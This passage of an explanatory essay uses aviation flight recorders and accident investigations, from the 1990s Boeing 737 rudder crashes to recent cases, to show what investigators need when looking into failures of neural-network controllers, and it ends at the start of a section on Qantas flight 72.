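# Flight recorders and ICAO accident investigation as a model for investigating failures of learned systems

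## What flight recorders and Annex 13 investigations do, and how a neural controller differs

A flight recorder is a crash-protected device that stores information about a flight so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, requires large commercial aircraft to carry two (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *Backgrounder*, 2020). The flight data recorder (FDR) stores measurements of the aircraft's motion, controls and systems. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores cockpit sound, including the crew's speech. Newspapers call both recorders black boxes, although they are orange to make them easier to find at a crash site.

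After a crash, the recorders go to a state body that works under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Annex 13 sets international standards for aircraft accident investigation. The state body conducts a safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent further accidents. Courts and regulators deal with blame and liability.

Researchers have proposed similar recorders and inquiries for robots and other AI systems. Neural networks control many of those systems, and their internal workings are much harder to capture in a list of measurements than an airliner's.

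### One crash, from wreckage to findings

On 15 January 2023 an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner flown by Nepal's Yeti Airlines, crashed on its approach to Pokhara, killing all 72 people on board. Three days later Nepal's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission had both flight recorders, according to Gate Checked's *Crashed Yeti Aircraft Propellers Were Accidentally Feathered*.

Recovery can take longer, as it did after Atlas Air 3591, a cargo flight, crashed near Houston on 23 February 2019. The state of the site made the recorders hard to locate, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did not recover the voice recorder until 1 March. Its engineers then inspected the memory boards for damage and water before listening to the recording.

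The next step is readout, which Airbus describes as downloading, decoding, validating and analysing the data. Few countries have the laboratories for it, and those that do often help the others. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has done readouts for countries including New Zealand, Indonesia and Bangladesh, according to its page *Black box flight recorders*, and Nepal sent the Yeti recorders to Singapore.

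The two recordings made sense only when compared. On the voice recording, the pilot flying called for more flap (the panels on the wing that add lift at low speed), and the other pilot confirmed it. The flight data showed that the flaps did not move. Instead, the rotation speed of both propellers dropped below 25% and engine torque fell towards zero. This pattern is typical of feathered propellers, whose blades have turned edge-on to the airflow and no longer pull the aircraft forward. Nepal's commission published these findings in its preliminary report a month after the crash.

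Physical evidence supported the same conclusion. One investigator told The Kathmandu Post that the team had found the levers pulled down at the crash site (*Feathered propellers resulted in loss of thrust says crash report*, 2023). The levers' position is weak evidence by itself, since the impact may have moved them, but the flight data remove most of that doubt because they show that the propellers lost speed before the impact. Gate Checked describes a video of the aircraft flying nose-high and then banking sharply to the left, as one would expect if it had lost thrust and then stalled.

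Radar and similar tracking data are most useful for locating an aircraft, or for locating two aircraft relative to each other. After a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, investigators plotted the jet's path from ADS-B, a system by which aircraft broadcast their own position, and the helicopter's from a composite of several sources. Both tracks appear in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. The ATSB also combines recorder data, radar, eyewitness reports, radio traffic and wreckage analysis in a single animated reconstruction, where a mistake in one source tends to show up as a conflict with another.

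In February 2023, an official told The Kathmandu Post that nobody could yet establish what had happened and that it was unclear why the pilots had delayed extending the flaps. In its final report that December, the commission found that the most probable cause was the inadvertent movement of both condition levers, which can feather the propellers, to the feathered position. On the ATR 72, these levers are close to the flap lever.

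A report of this kind ends with safety recommendations, which the investigator makes to a regulator or company but cannot enforce. One American recommendation is directly relevant to the Yeti crash, where neither recorder could show the pilot's hand. The NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* says the agency has long called for cameras in airliner cockpits, and that video would have helped greatly in explaining what crews did in crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia. At the time, the rules still required only the two traditional recorders.

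### What the recorders store

Both devices usually sit in the tail, which tends to survive a crash best. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* gives the protection standard, which requires them to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity lasting 6.5 milliseconds, a fire of 1,100 °C for 30 minutes, and the water pressure at 20,000 feet. Contact with water activates a beacon that emits an acoustic signal, and its battery lasts 30 days.

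The voice recorder has four channels. Besides speech, investigators can use the pitch of an engine's noise to work out its speed, and a click to tell when somebody moved a switch. In the United States, a committee listens to the recording and writes the transcript. Its members usually come from the NTSB, the regulator, the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The committee uses the time codes on air traffic control tapes to time the transcript. Congress has barred the NTSB from releasing the audio. Older tape recorders kept the last 30 minutes and digital ones kept two hours. ICAO has since raised the requirement to 25 hours, and Airbus now offers recorders that meet it.

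The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of data. Each quantity it records, such as rudder position, is called a parameter and has a defined meaning, range, accuracy and sampling rate (how many times a second it is recorded). American law lists 91 parameters, in the eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, and the last three apply only to Boeing 737s. The legal list has grown over the decades, but manufacturers often go well beyond it. An Airbus A350 can record around 3,500 parameters.

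Many aircraft also carry a quick access recorder, which has no crash protection but stores much the same data on a medium that ground staff can remove or download in minutes. Airlines use it for routine monitoring, in which software searches data from ordinary flights for approaches that were too fast or flaps that were extended late. The NTSB favours such programmes because they let an operator correct a habit before it causes an accident.

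The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012) gives the technical details for each parameter. Its entry for pitch attitude, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon, reads as follows.

| Parameter | Range | Accuracy | Seconds between samples | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch attitude | ±75° | ±2° | 1, or 0.25 on airliners built after 19 August 2002 | 0.5° |

An airliner in normal service seldom points its nose more than about 20° up or down, but the recorder's range is ±75° because investigators mostly need data from abnormal flights. A recorder that could measure only up to 30° would produce a flat line through the seconds that mattered most.

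Accuracy is the maximum permitted difference between the recorded angle and the true one. Investigators use it to judge what a reading can prove. With a tolerance of 2°, a recorded 11° does not prove that the nose was above 10°. The limit also applies while the angle is changing at its fastest, when a slow sensor would give a misleading reading.

Resolution is the smallest change the recorder can register. It is finer than the accuracy because investigators can use small changes even when the absolute reading is wrong. A sensor that reads 1.5° too high throughout the flight still shows a half-degree movement, which reveals when the nose began to rise.

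The sampling rate affects how well investigators can put events in order. If the nose is rising at 10° a second, readings are 10° apart at one sample a second and 2.5° apart at four. With the higher rate, investigators may be able to tell whether the pilot pulled back before or after the nose rose. However, the appendix only requires different parameters to agree in time to within one second, which limits how much faster sampling can help.

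The recorder stores its measurements as binary numbers, which investigators can interpret only if they know the scale. For example, if 0 stands for −75° and each further unit adds half a degree, a stored 212 means that the nose was 31° up. American rules therefore require the airline to keep documents for converting every recorded value into engineering units, and to check the conversion against real measurements over the parameter's full range.

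### Who investigates, and by when

The state where the accident happened leads the investigation, though it may delegate all or part of the work to another state or to a regional body. The states where the aircraft is registered, where its operator is based, where its designer is based and where its manufacturer assembled it also have a right to take part. Each may appoint an accredited representative to take part on its behalf, along with advisers. In the Yeti case, Nepal was the state of occurrence, of registry and of the operator, and France took part as the state of design and manufacture. A state that lost many citizens has a smaller role. It may send an expert, who can visit the scene, see the factual information the leading state releases, and receive the final report, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

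The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator. Within 30 days, it must issue a preliminary report that states established facts and does not analyze causes. ICAO lets the state leading the investigation keep this report confidential, but IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association, says the authority should publish it when an accident draws heightened public attention.

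Before the final report is published, the participating states receive a draft and have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The state leading the investigation should append any comments it rejects, so readers can see where the investigators disagreed. The report has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. It should be public within 12 months if possible; if not, the state must publish an interim statement on every anniversary of the accident.

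The phrase "if possible" allows long delays, even when investigators have the recorders. Air India flight 171 crashed at Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, and 260 people died. On the first anniversary, India's investigators issued only an interim statement, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) reported that in July they told the Supreme Court they expected a draft final report in about October. On 18 November the investigation was still in its "final stage", according to the Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026).

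### A controller that nobody wrote

In a conventional autopilot, engineers write the rule that turns measurements into commands. A simple rule might move the elevator (the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose) by half a degree for each degree of error in pitch. Every number in that rule has a purpose that someone can look up.

A learned controller is a system whose actions are computed by a neural network trained on data, not by rules that people wrote. A toy version shows the difference. It has two inputs: *p*, the number of degrees by which the nose is above its target, and *r*, the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second. From these the network computes three intermediate numbers, replacing any negative result with zero:

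- *a* = max(0, 0.6*p* + 0.5*r*)
- *b* = max(0, 0.3*p* − 0.8*r*)
- *c* = max(0, −0.5*p* − 0.6*r*)

It then combines them into an elevator command, −0.7*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.8*c*. A negative command pushes the nose down. If the nose is 4° too high and already falling at 1° a second, *a* is 1.9, *b* is 2.0 and *c* is 0, so the command is −1.13°, a gentle push down.

The nine fixed multipliers (0.6, 0.5 and so on) are the weights, which determine what the network computes and stay the same from one flight to the next. A training program set them, not an engineer. It started from random values and adjusted them over many examples or simulated flights until the network produced good commands. The values *a*, *b* and *c* are activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, and they change with every new sensor reading.

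Some networks also carry memory from one step to the next. In the example, this memory could be a number *m*. At each step the network sets *m* to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times *a*, then subtracts half of the new *m* from the command. The sensor readings above now give a command of about −1.2° if *m* starts at 0, but about −2.1° if earlier events have left it at 2. An investigator who knew only the sensor values at that instant could not tell which command to expect.

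A patient person could work out what each activation does in a network that has only three. Useful networks are much bigger. A network with ten sensor inputs and three layers of 256 activations is still small by current standards, but it has more than 130,000 weights and produces 768 activations every time it issues a command.

A flight recorder suits the inputs and outputs of such a network well, because sensor readings and elevator commands are physical quantities, and an engineer can write a table entry for each of them. The activations in between are harder to document. Their number is only part of the difficulty, since an A350 already records more parameters than this network has activations. The harder part is filling in the table for *b*. An engineer can observe its range but cannot state its accuracy, which means closeness to a true value. A computer can copy *b* perfectly, but nothing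 outside the network provides a true value to check the copy against. An engineer also cannot write the conversion document. A stored 212 converts to 31° of pitch, but a *b* of 2.0 does not convert to any one physical quantity, because it blends angle and rate in a proportion that resulted from training.

Aviation investigators can reach findings about things no recorder captures, such as what a pilot was thinking. Nepal's commission inferred a pilot's slip from what the crew said, what the aircraft did and where the levers stood, and it could draw on long experience of how people confuse one control with another. By contrast, a computer can store every internal number in a neural network, or perhaps recompute it later, but the numbers come without labels, and investigators have little experience of how such systems go wrong. How far the aviation model can help depends on how much of its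 success came from measurements whose meaning engineers had fixed before take-off, and how much from the rules about who investigates and what they must publish.

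## How the mandatory parameter lists grew, and what the crashes of the 1990s showed

In 1958 an American airliner had to record five quantities, including the time. The American list now has 91. Many of the additions followed accidents that investigators could not explain, or could explain only after years of work, so the list's growth gives some evidence of how much recorded measurements help investigators. The most useful evidence comes from two Boeing 737s that rolled over and dived into the ground in 1991 and 1994.

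### From scratched foil to digital recorders

American regulators first ordered airlines to carry flight recorders in the early 1940s, after a series of crashes, but withdrew the rule in 1944 because wartime shortages had held up development of a suitable device. They tried again in 1947 and gave up a year later. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), a history by a recorder specialist at the NTSB, describes a third attempt in 1957, which succeeded. From July 1958, airliners that weighed more than 12,500 pounds and flew above 25,000 feet had to record altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time.

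The recorders of that period used a separate stylus to scratch a line for each quantity on a strip of metal foil. The foil moved about six inches an hour, so a minute of flight took up about a tenth of an inch, and a whole accident often fitted into that space. An investigator read the scratches through a microscope, measured how far each lay from a reference line, and converted the distance into feet or knots. The work was slow and relied heavily on the investigator's judgement.

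The rules later required recorders to log when a pilot pressed the microphone button, which helps investigators align the flight data with recordings of radio traffic. The same foil recorder appears as a five-parameter device in some documents and a six-parameter device in others, depending on whether they count time as a parameter.

In 1972 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, required digital recorders that captured a longer list of parameters, including pitch and roll, engine thrust, flaps, and the flight controls. But the rule covered only aircraft types certified after September 1969. A type certificate approves a design, and a manufacturer can build updated versions under it for decades. The Boeing 707, 727 and 737 and the Douglas DC-8 and DC-9 all had older certificates, so a 737 built in 1985 could still carry the 1957 type of recorder.

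The next change came in 1987, after a review of the NTSB's accident and incident files from January 1983 to February 1986. The FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1987) reports that 37 foil recorders, or 48% (which implies a sample of about 77), had at least one parameter that was already malfunctioning before the event. Its later statement that 48% of the recorders "were not functioning" overstates the finding, since a recorder with a dead airspeed trace may still have a good altitude trace. The sample contains only aircraft that had an accident or incident, but a stuck stylus does not affect the flight, so the failure rate in the rest of the fleet was probably similar. For the same reason, an airline could easily miss the fault until somebody needed the data.

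The 1987 rule gave airlines two years to replace foil with digital recorders. By 1994, a deadline that the FAA later moved to May 1995, the older types also had to record 11 parameters. The new ones were pitch, roll, forward acceleration, the thrust of each engine, and the position of either the control column or the elevator. Newly built aircraft of the older types had to record 17, among them the position of either the rudder or its pedals. (The rudder is the panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right.)

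Two commenters on the proposal wanted the 17-parameter list to apply to existing aircraft too, within two years. The FAA agreed that investigators would learn more from it, but did not believe that the six extra parameters, which included the rudder, would improve safety enough to justify their cost.

In December 1987, Congress ordered the FAA to make new rules in line with the NTSB's recommendations. The FAA's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Recorders* (1988) gives two reasons for the new rules. New electronic cockpits produced far more information than the old recorders could keep, and commuter airlines, which were growing quickly, were not required to carry flight data recorders. The NTSB had also warned that the Airbus A320 would need much better data. The A320 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers that move the control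 surfaces.

Airlines objected that the FAA was asking for too much too soon, a year after its last change. The agency cut its proposed list from 32 parameters to 28, made the others optional where feasible, and allowed three years for the change instead of the proposed two. The NTSB counts 31 parameters in the same rule, perhaps because it treats the optional ones differently. The list applied to airliners built after 11 October 1991 and to some older ones that already had the necessary digital wiring.

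### Two crashes without rudder data

On 3 March 1991 United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, was turning towards the runway at Colorado Springs when it rolled rapidly to the right and dived almost vertically into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. The flight recorder stored altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and microphone use. It did not record roll angle or any information about the rudder, the ailerons (the wing panels that roll the aircraft) or the pilots' controls.

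Investigators considered both a fault in the rudder system and a rotor, a rolling mass of air that can form downwind of mountains. The weather favoured rotors that day, and some witnesses described something like one, but investigators knew too little about rotors to decide whether one could have turned the aircraft over. The NTSB's 1992 report gave no probable cause.

USAir flight 427, another 737, was approaching Pittsburgh on 8 September 1994 when it rolled to the left and dived, killing all 132 people on board. USAir had already fitted the 11-parameter recorder that the law would require the following May. This one also stored fuel flow and exhaust temperature, for a total of 13 parameters, according to the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999). Investigators had the roll angle twice a second and the pitch angle four times a second, but they still had no record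 of sideways acceleration or the positions of the rudder and its pedals.

The NTSB announced a probable cause on 24 March 1999, at the end of the longest aviation investigation in its 32-year history. The 737 had flown into another aircraft's wake, and when a pilot pressed the right pedal to correct the disturbance, the rudder swung fully left. A hydraulic unit moves the rudder, and a valve in that unit directs the fluid with two slides, one inside the other. The Board concluded that the outer slide had most likely jammed against its housing and that the inner slide had then travelled too far, sending the fluid the wrong way.

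The valve showed no obvious physical evidence of a jam. The NTSB relied on tests of the rudder unit from the wreckage and of a new one, flights through wake turbulence, computer simulations, and a study of the pilots' breathing and speech on the voice recording. In a test with an extreme difference in temperature, the valve from the wreckage jammed. The NTSB also concluded that the same kind of reversal had most likely brought down United 585 eight years earlier.

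### The comparison of February 1995

Five months after the Pittsburgh crash, with the cause still unknown, the NTSB wrote to the head of the FAA to ask for longer parameter lists. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) compares the two 737s with two turboprop airliners that had accidents in 1994. The manufacturers and the airline had chosen to record more parameters on both turboprops than the law required.

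| Accident | Parameters | Relevant data | Progress of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United 585, Boeing 737, March 1991 | 5 | Heading, but no roll angle or control positions | No probable cause in the 1992 report |
| USAir 427, Boeing 737, September 1994 | 11 required, 13 recorded | Roll and pitch, but no rudder or pedal positions | Probable cause in March 1999 |
| American Eagle 4184, ATR 72, October 1994 | 98 | Airflow angle, aileron position, flaps, autopilot status | Key events within hours of the recorder's arrival |
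| American Eagle 3641, Saab 340B, February 1994 | 128 | Propeller speed and power lever positions | Data explained the engine failures and pointed to the crew |

The ATR 72 was circling over Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago, when it rolled to the right and dived. All 68 people on board died. Its recorder stored the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. As the aircraft descended through 9,400 feet, the flaps began to retract and the angle of attack rose. When the angle reached 5°, the autopilot disconnected, and within a quarter of a second the ailerons moved almost as far as they could towards a right roll. They moved back when the angle fell below 5°, then deflected to the right again when it returned to 5°.

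These readings showed that the movement of the ailerons accounted for the aircraft's roll, so investigators could focus on what had moved the ailerons. The recorder also let them rule out the trim, the setting that holds a control in a chosen position. This aircraft had a history of trim trouble, but the trim had worked normally on the last flight. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations within days.

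Both of the Saab's engines failed as it descended towards Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and everyone survived the forced landing. The data showed both propellers speeding up far beyond their limit at 9,040 feet, just as the power levers moved behind the flight idle position, which the flight manual forbids in the air. Similar propellers on another turboprop airliner had been affected by control system faults, but the recorded lever positions let the NTSB rule out such a fault here.

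The comparison is suggestive, but the NTSB chose these four accidents to support a request. The letter contains no count of investigations that went quickly with a poor recorder or slowly with a good one. Some of the faults were also harder to find than others. A valve can jam and release without leaving a mark, whereas the Saab's pilots survived and could answer questions.

The two time spans also measure different things. Investigators found the key events at Roselawn within hours, but the NTSB did not give a probable cause until July 1996, when it attributed the movement of the ailerons to a ridge of ice on the wings. The March 1999 date for USAir 427 is when the NTSB gave its probable cause. Reaching a probable cause therefore took 20 months for Roselawn and 54 for USAir 427, which is still a large difference but much smaller than a comparison of hours with years suggests.

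The comparison also does not show that 98 parameters are better than 13 just because there are more of them. Investigators understood the Roselawn dive from perhaps five of the 98. On USAir 427, a record of the rudder's position would probably have helped investigators more than 80 other parameters.

Incidents on other 737s are a closer comparison because the aircraft type is the same. After the two crashes, the NTSB investigated 12 cases in which a 737's rudder had behaved oddly or the aircraft had rolled without a command. None of the recorders held control positions or sideways acceleration, so investigators had little evidence beyond what the pilots remembered. The FAA's July 1996 proposal, filed with its *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; New Task* (1995), gives the number of such incidents as 28.

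French investigators had more data. Quick access recorders gave them about 206 parameters for each of three unexplained rudder movements on Air France 737s in the summer of 1993. In February 1995 the NTSB was still studying the French data to see whether they helped explain the two crashes.

### Two explanations for the same data

An incident on a third 737 provided much stronger evidence of how the missing parameters hindered investigators. In June 1996 Eastwind Airlines flight 517 was descending towards Richmond, Virginia, when it swung and rolled to the right. It was flying fast enough for the ailerons to overcome the rudder, and the crew landed safely. The flight recorder stored 11 parameters and recorded the heading once a second.

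The NTSB and Boeing each built a computer simulation of the event. Both began with the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder movements to keep the aircraft steady.

In the NTSB's version, the yaw damper suddenly moved the rudder nearly 4° to the right. The captain pushed hard on the left pedal, the valve reversed, and the rudder went further right, to about 6.5°. In Boeing's version, a yaw damper fault had been holding the rudder off-centre since before take-off, and the pilots had trimmed the aircraft to compensate. When the fault cleared, the rudder swung left. A pilot then pressed the right pedal, which moved the rudder about 6° to the right.

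The rudder could have reached almost the same position because of a dangerous valve or because of an ordinary but unhelpful push on a pedal. According to the NTSB, simulations of both causes matched the recorded headings to within 1°.

Boeing and the NTSB disagreed about what happened between two consecutive heading readings. Boeing drew a curve through the readings that included a brief swing to the left between them. The NTSB found no evidence of that swing but admitted that it could not rule it out. It added that fewer simulations would probably have fitted the data if the readings had been more frequent.

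The Board rejected Boeing's version mainly because of evidence from the pilots. Both remembered the captain pressing the left pedal with great force, but Boeing's version required a light push on the right one. It also required the pilot to react faster than the captain did on a later test flight, when he took about three-fifths of a second despite knowing that a rudder upset was coming. This reasoning is persuasive, but it depended on interviewing two surviving pilots, and the pilots of United 585 and USAir 427 died in the crashes.

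The lack of data also allowed the FAA to doubt the theory that the rudder had reversed. In May 1998 it was still telling the NTSB that neither tests nor years of service had produced evidence of a reversal in flight. Recordings of the rudder and pedals would have settled the question, because they move in opposite directions in a reversal and together under the other explanation. This is a better argument for longer parameter lists than the comparison of four accidents, because we know exactly which measurements would have distinguished the two explanations.

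### Why recording one control was not enough

Under the rules of the time, an airliner with conventional controls could record either the pilot's control or the surface it moves, as long as one could be derived from the other. This saved capacity on tape recorders, which could typically store only 64 numbers a second. The second measurement also seems redundant on an aircraft that is working normally. If 2 inches of pedal gives 10° of rudder, to take a made-up figure, an engineer can calculate the rudder's position from a recording of the pedal's.

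Calculating the rudder's position from the pedals, or the reverse, assumes that the connection between them works. On USAir 427, in the NTSB's reconstruction, the pilot pressed the right pedal and the rudder went left. If the recorder had stored only the pedal positions, investigators would have calculated a right rudder and could not have explained why the aircraft turned left. If it had stored only the rudder position, they would have calculated a push on the left pedal and concluded that a pilot had steered the aircraft into the ground. Either recorder would have complied with the law, and airlines could still have chosen either one if the FAA had extended the 17-parameter list to older aircraft in 1987.

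An incident at Heathrow in October 1993 shows the value of having both measurements. The nose of a British Airways 747 dropped just after take-off, and the captain avoided the ground only by pulling back hard on the control column. The quick access recorder had stored the positions of the column and each of the four elevators separately, so British investigators could establish that the two right elevators had moved down without a command, just as the landing gear retracted. From the column position alone, they would have calculated that all four elevators were pushing the nose up.

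On the 737, the pilot's controls and the control surfaces do not always move together, even when the parts work properly. The yaw damper, for example, moves the rudder without moving the pedals. In other conditions a surface can push back on the pilot's control, so investigators cannot tell from matching positions which of the two moved first.

For this reason the NTSB also wanted recorders to store how hard pilots press on the controls. In its simulation of the Eastwind flight, the captain pressed with as much as 500 pounds on a left pedal that hardly moved, although lower forces also fitted the data. Boeing's version needed about 54 pounds on the right pedal, which would have moved an inch at most. The pedals would have moved little in either case, but a record of the force would have shown whether the captain was struggling against the rudder.

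The FAA had seen part of the problem in 1987, when it remarked that fly-by-wire removes the one-to-one relation between the crew's inputs and the controls' response. Computers on such an aircraft may move a control surface without any pilot input, as they did on Qantas flight 72 in 2008. Even so, the FAA did not change the rule for conventional aircraft for another ten years.

When the FAA finally proposed to require both measurements, several companies objected. Embraer, a Brazilian manufacturer, said it could show how to derive one from the other on its own aircraft. Airbus wanted the law to accept any value that was "able to be determined" from other data. Piedmont, an American regional airline, thought a second measurement unnecessary except where hydraulic power moves the surface. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) rejects all three requests on the ground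 that derived values are less reliable than recorded ones and may depend on too many variables to support a finding.

Piedmont had the best case of the three, because a cable that runs straight from a pedal to a rudder can fail in fewer ways than a hydraulic valve, though it can still snap or jam. Embraer's demonstration would have been inadequate, since a test on a sound aircraft cannot show what happens on a broken one. Anyone who plans to log a neural controller's inputs and recompute its activations later is similarly assuming that the computer in the accident did what the copy in the laboratory does.

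### The 1997 rule and what it cost

The FAA's rule of July 1997 lists 88 parameters. The NTSB had asked for slightly more, and the FAA combined some of them. A working group of airlines, manufacturers, pilots and officials had spent five months on a draft without reaching agreement. One dispute was over Europe's requirement of 57 parameters. The FAA matched the first 57 on its list to the European ones and then added 31, the last of which is the force on the pilots' controls.

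The number of parameters an aircraft had to record still depended on its age. The full list applied only to aircraft built from August 2002, and those built in the two years before that had to record 57. Most of the oldest aircraft had to record only 18 to 22, and operators had until August 2001 to comply. Those parameters now had to include both the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces.

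The NTSB had argued in 1995 that improving an older aircraft's recorder would cost less than 7 cents a passenger. It took its highest estimate of $70,000 per aircraft and assumed 150 seats, 65% of them full, three flights a day and ten more years of service, which gives about 1.07 million passengers, or 6.6 cents each. For the 737s, which the NTSB regarded as urgent, the few extra parameters would cost $10,000 to $20,000 per aircraft, or 1 to 2 cents a passenger on the same assumptions.

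The estimate covers equipment and labour but not the income an airline loses while an aircraft is in the hangar. It also fits large aircraft better than small ones. The makers of the ATR turboprops put the cost for their planes at $109,000 each, spread over fewer seats. Fairchild, which built 19-seat airliners, told the FAA that operators would improve safety more by spending the money on something else.

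The letter gives a price but no estimate of how many accidents the data would prevent, so it could not be used to answer Fairchild. The FAA conceded that recorders do not prevent accidents by themselves and that the benefit might not be immediate. It went ahead because it expected the data to help explain accidents and to reveal dangerous trends before they caused one.

The deadline caused more conflict than the cost. The NTSB wanted every 737 to record the extra parameters by the end of 1995. The FAA replied that this would ground large numbers of aircraft, and that airlines might then have to modify them a second time for the wider rule. The Eastwind incident happened almost six months after the NTSB's proposed date, on an aircraft that still did not record rudder data. In February 1999 a Metrojet 737 had an unexplained rudder movement. The aircraft was due for major maintenance the next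 month, but the airline did not plan to upgrade its recorder until 2001. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's slowness had significantly hampered its investigations.

The three parameters that bring the present list to 91 come from the same crashes. In 1999 the NTSB asked for 737 recorders to show what the yaw damper was doing and whether the standby rudder system was on. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008) added the three parameters for 737s built after 18 August 2000. The rule came nine years after the NTSB's request and 17 years after the Colorado Springs crash.

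The lists were late partly because investigators had drawn them up from earlier accidents. For decades, many of the crashes they studied involved wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), runway overruns, or sound aircraft that flew into the ground. Explaining those crashes mostly requires data on speed, altitude and acceleration, so the lists contained little about the flight controls. The FAA admitted in its 1996 proposal that, before better recorders arrived, investigators had assumed many accidents were pilot error because they could identify no other cause.

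As a safeguard, American certification rules required engineers to consider whether any novel or unique feature of an aircraft needed its own recorded parameters. The NTSB thought the 737's rudder justified extra parameters because of its service history and because the 737 was the only airliner with two wing-mounted engines whose rudder was a single panel moved by a single actuator. The safeguard still depends on someone recognising in advance which feature of a new design is likely to matter.

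### Data that never reached the investigators

A good parameter list is useless if the recorder burns, sinks, loses power or overwrites its data. The first American recorders had to survive a shock of 100 g, and most sat near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where impact and fire often ruined them. In the 1960s the FAA moved them towards the tail and raised the shock requirement to 1,000 g, and it is now 3,400 g. Experience also showed that magnetic tape could survive the short, hot fire in the official test but fail in a longer, cooler one, so the current standard, as Grossi describes it, adds ten hours in an oven at 260 °C.

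When a flight data recording is lost, investigators can sometimes use data stored elsewhere on the aircraft. When a Lauda Air 767 broke up over Thailand in May 1991, fire destroyed the flight data tape. The voice recording suggested a problem with a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. The engine control computers had stored fault messages in memory chips with no crash protection. Technicians moved the chips to an undamaged unit and read messages from the last 390 hours of operation. The left engine's messages recorded the reverser's deployment, along with altitude, airspeed and thrust.

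Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Searchers did not find its recorders before the beacons' 30-day batteries ran out. Investigators learned from automatic maintenance messages sent by satellite that the aircraft's speed measurements had disagreed, but not how the pilots had responded. In May 2011, an underwater robot brought up both recorders from a depth of about 3,900 metres, with their data still readable. The data showed that the autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and that a pilot had then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

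ICAO afterwards tripled the required life of the beacons to 90 days. It also required new large airliners to transmit their position automatically when in distress, a rule that took effect in 2025 after several postponements. The signal narrows the search area, but investigators still have to recover the recorders.

Voice recordings have a different weakness, because the recorder replaces the oldest sound with the newest. In the 1960s regulators settled on 30 minutes, which is enough when the recording stops in a crash but often too little when the aircraft lands safely and its power stays on. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a 737 MAX 9 that had just left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed with no loss of life, but nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time, and its two-hour loop erased the recording of the emergency.

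The NTSB still found out why the panel came off, because the physical evidence showed that four bolts were missing. But the loss deprived investigators of the best record of how the crew communicated during the emergency and which warnings sounded in the cockpit.

ICAO and the European Union already required newly built large airliners to record 25 hours of sound. The FAA had proposed the same for new American aircraft in December 2023, a month before the Alaska accident. In May 2024 Congress passed a law that also covers existing passenger airliners, which have until 2030 to comply. Many American airliners may therefore still legally carry two-hour recorders in December 2026.

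Recorders may also stop before the crash, because they usually depend on the aircraft's electricity. Both recorders on Swissair flight 111 stopped nearly six minutes before it hit the sea off Nova Scotia in September 1998, with a fire on board. In March 1999, American and Canadian investigators asked for a separate power supply that could keep the voice recorder running for ten minutes. The FAA agreed within days and promised a proposal by the end of the summer, but according to Grossi it did not publish one until February 2005. The final rule, the FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008), required the separate supply only on newly built aircraft, from 2010.

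On 29 December 2024 Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, struck birds on its approach to Muan in South Korea, landed with its wheels up and hit a concrete structure beyond the runway. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. Both recorders stopped about four minutes before the impact, so investigators have no recording of the crew's last decisions or of how the aircraft responded. Boeing had built the aircraft in 2009, a year too early for the American requirement to apply.

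## Accident reports in which flight software was the problem

In the two 737 crashes, investigators lacked measurements of a mechanical part. On a fly-by-wire airliner, a computer chooses how the control surfaces move, and the recorder may store only the result. Investigators may then know the position of every surface but not why it moved. They faced this problem after an Airbus A330 dived twice in 2008. The recorders on two Boeing 737 MAXs that crashed in 2018 and 2019 stored the software's commands, which made its role easier to establish. Software design is also a suspected factor in an incident on an Airbus A320 in 2025. People wrote the software on all four aircraft rather than training it, but the cases show how far an investigation can get when the fault lies in a calculation.

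### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet, in clear weather, with 315 people on board. Its three air data units supplied the aircraft's other systems with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. At 12:40 local time, one of the units began sending false values. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. Brief stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, although the aircraft was not close to either condition.

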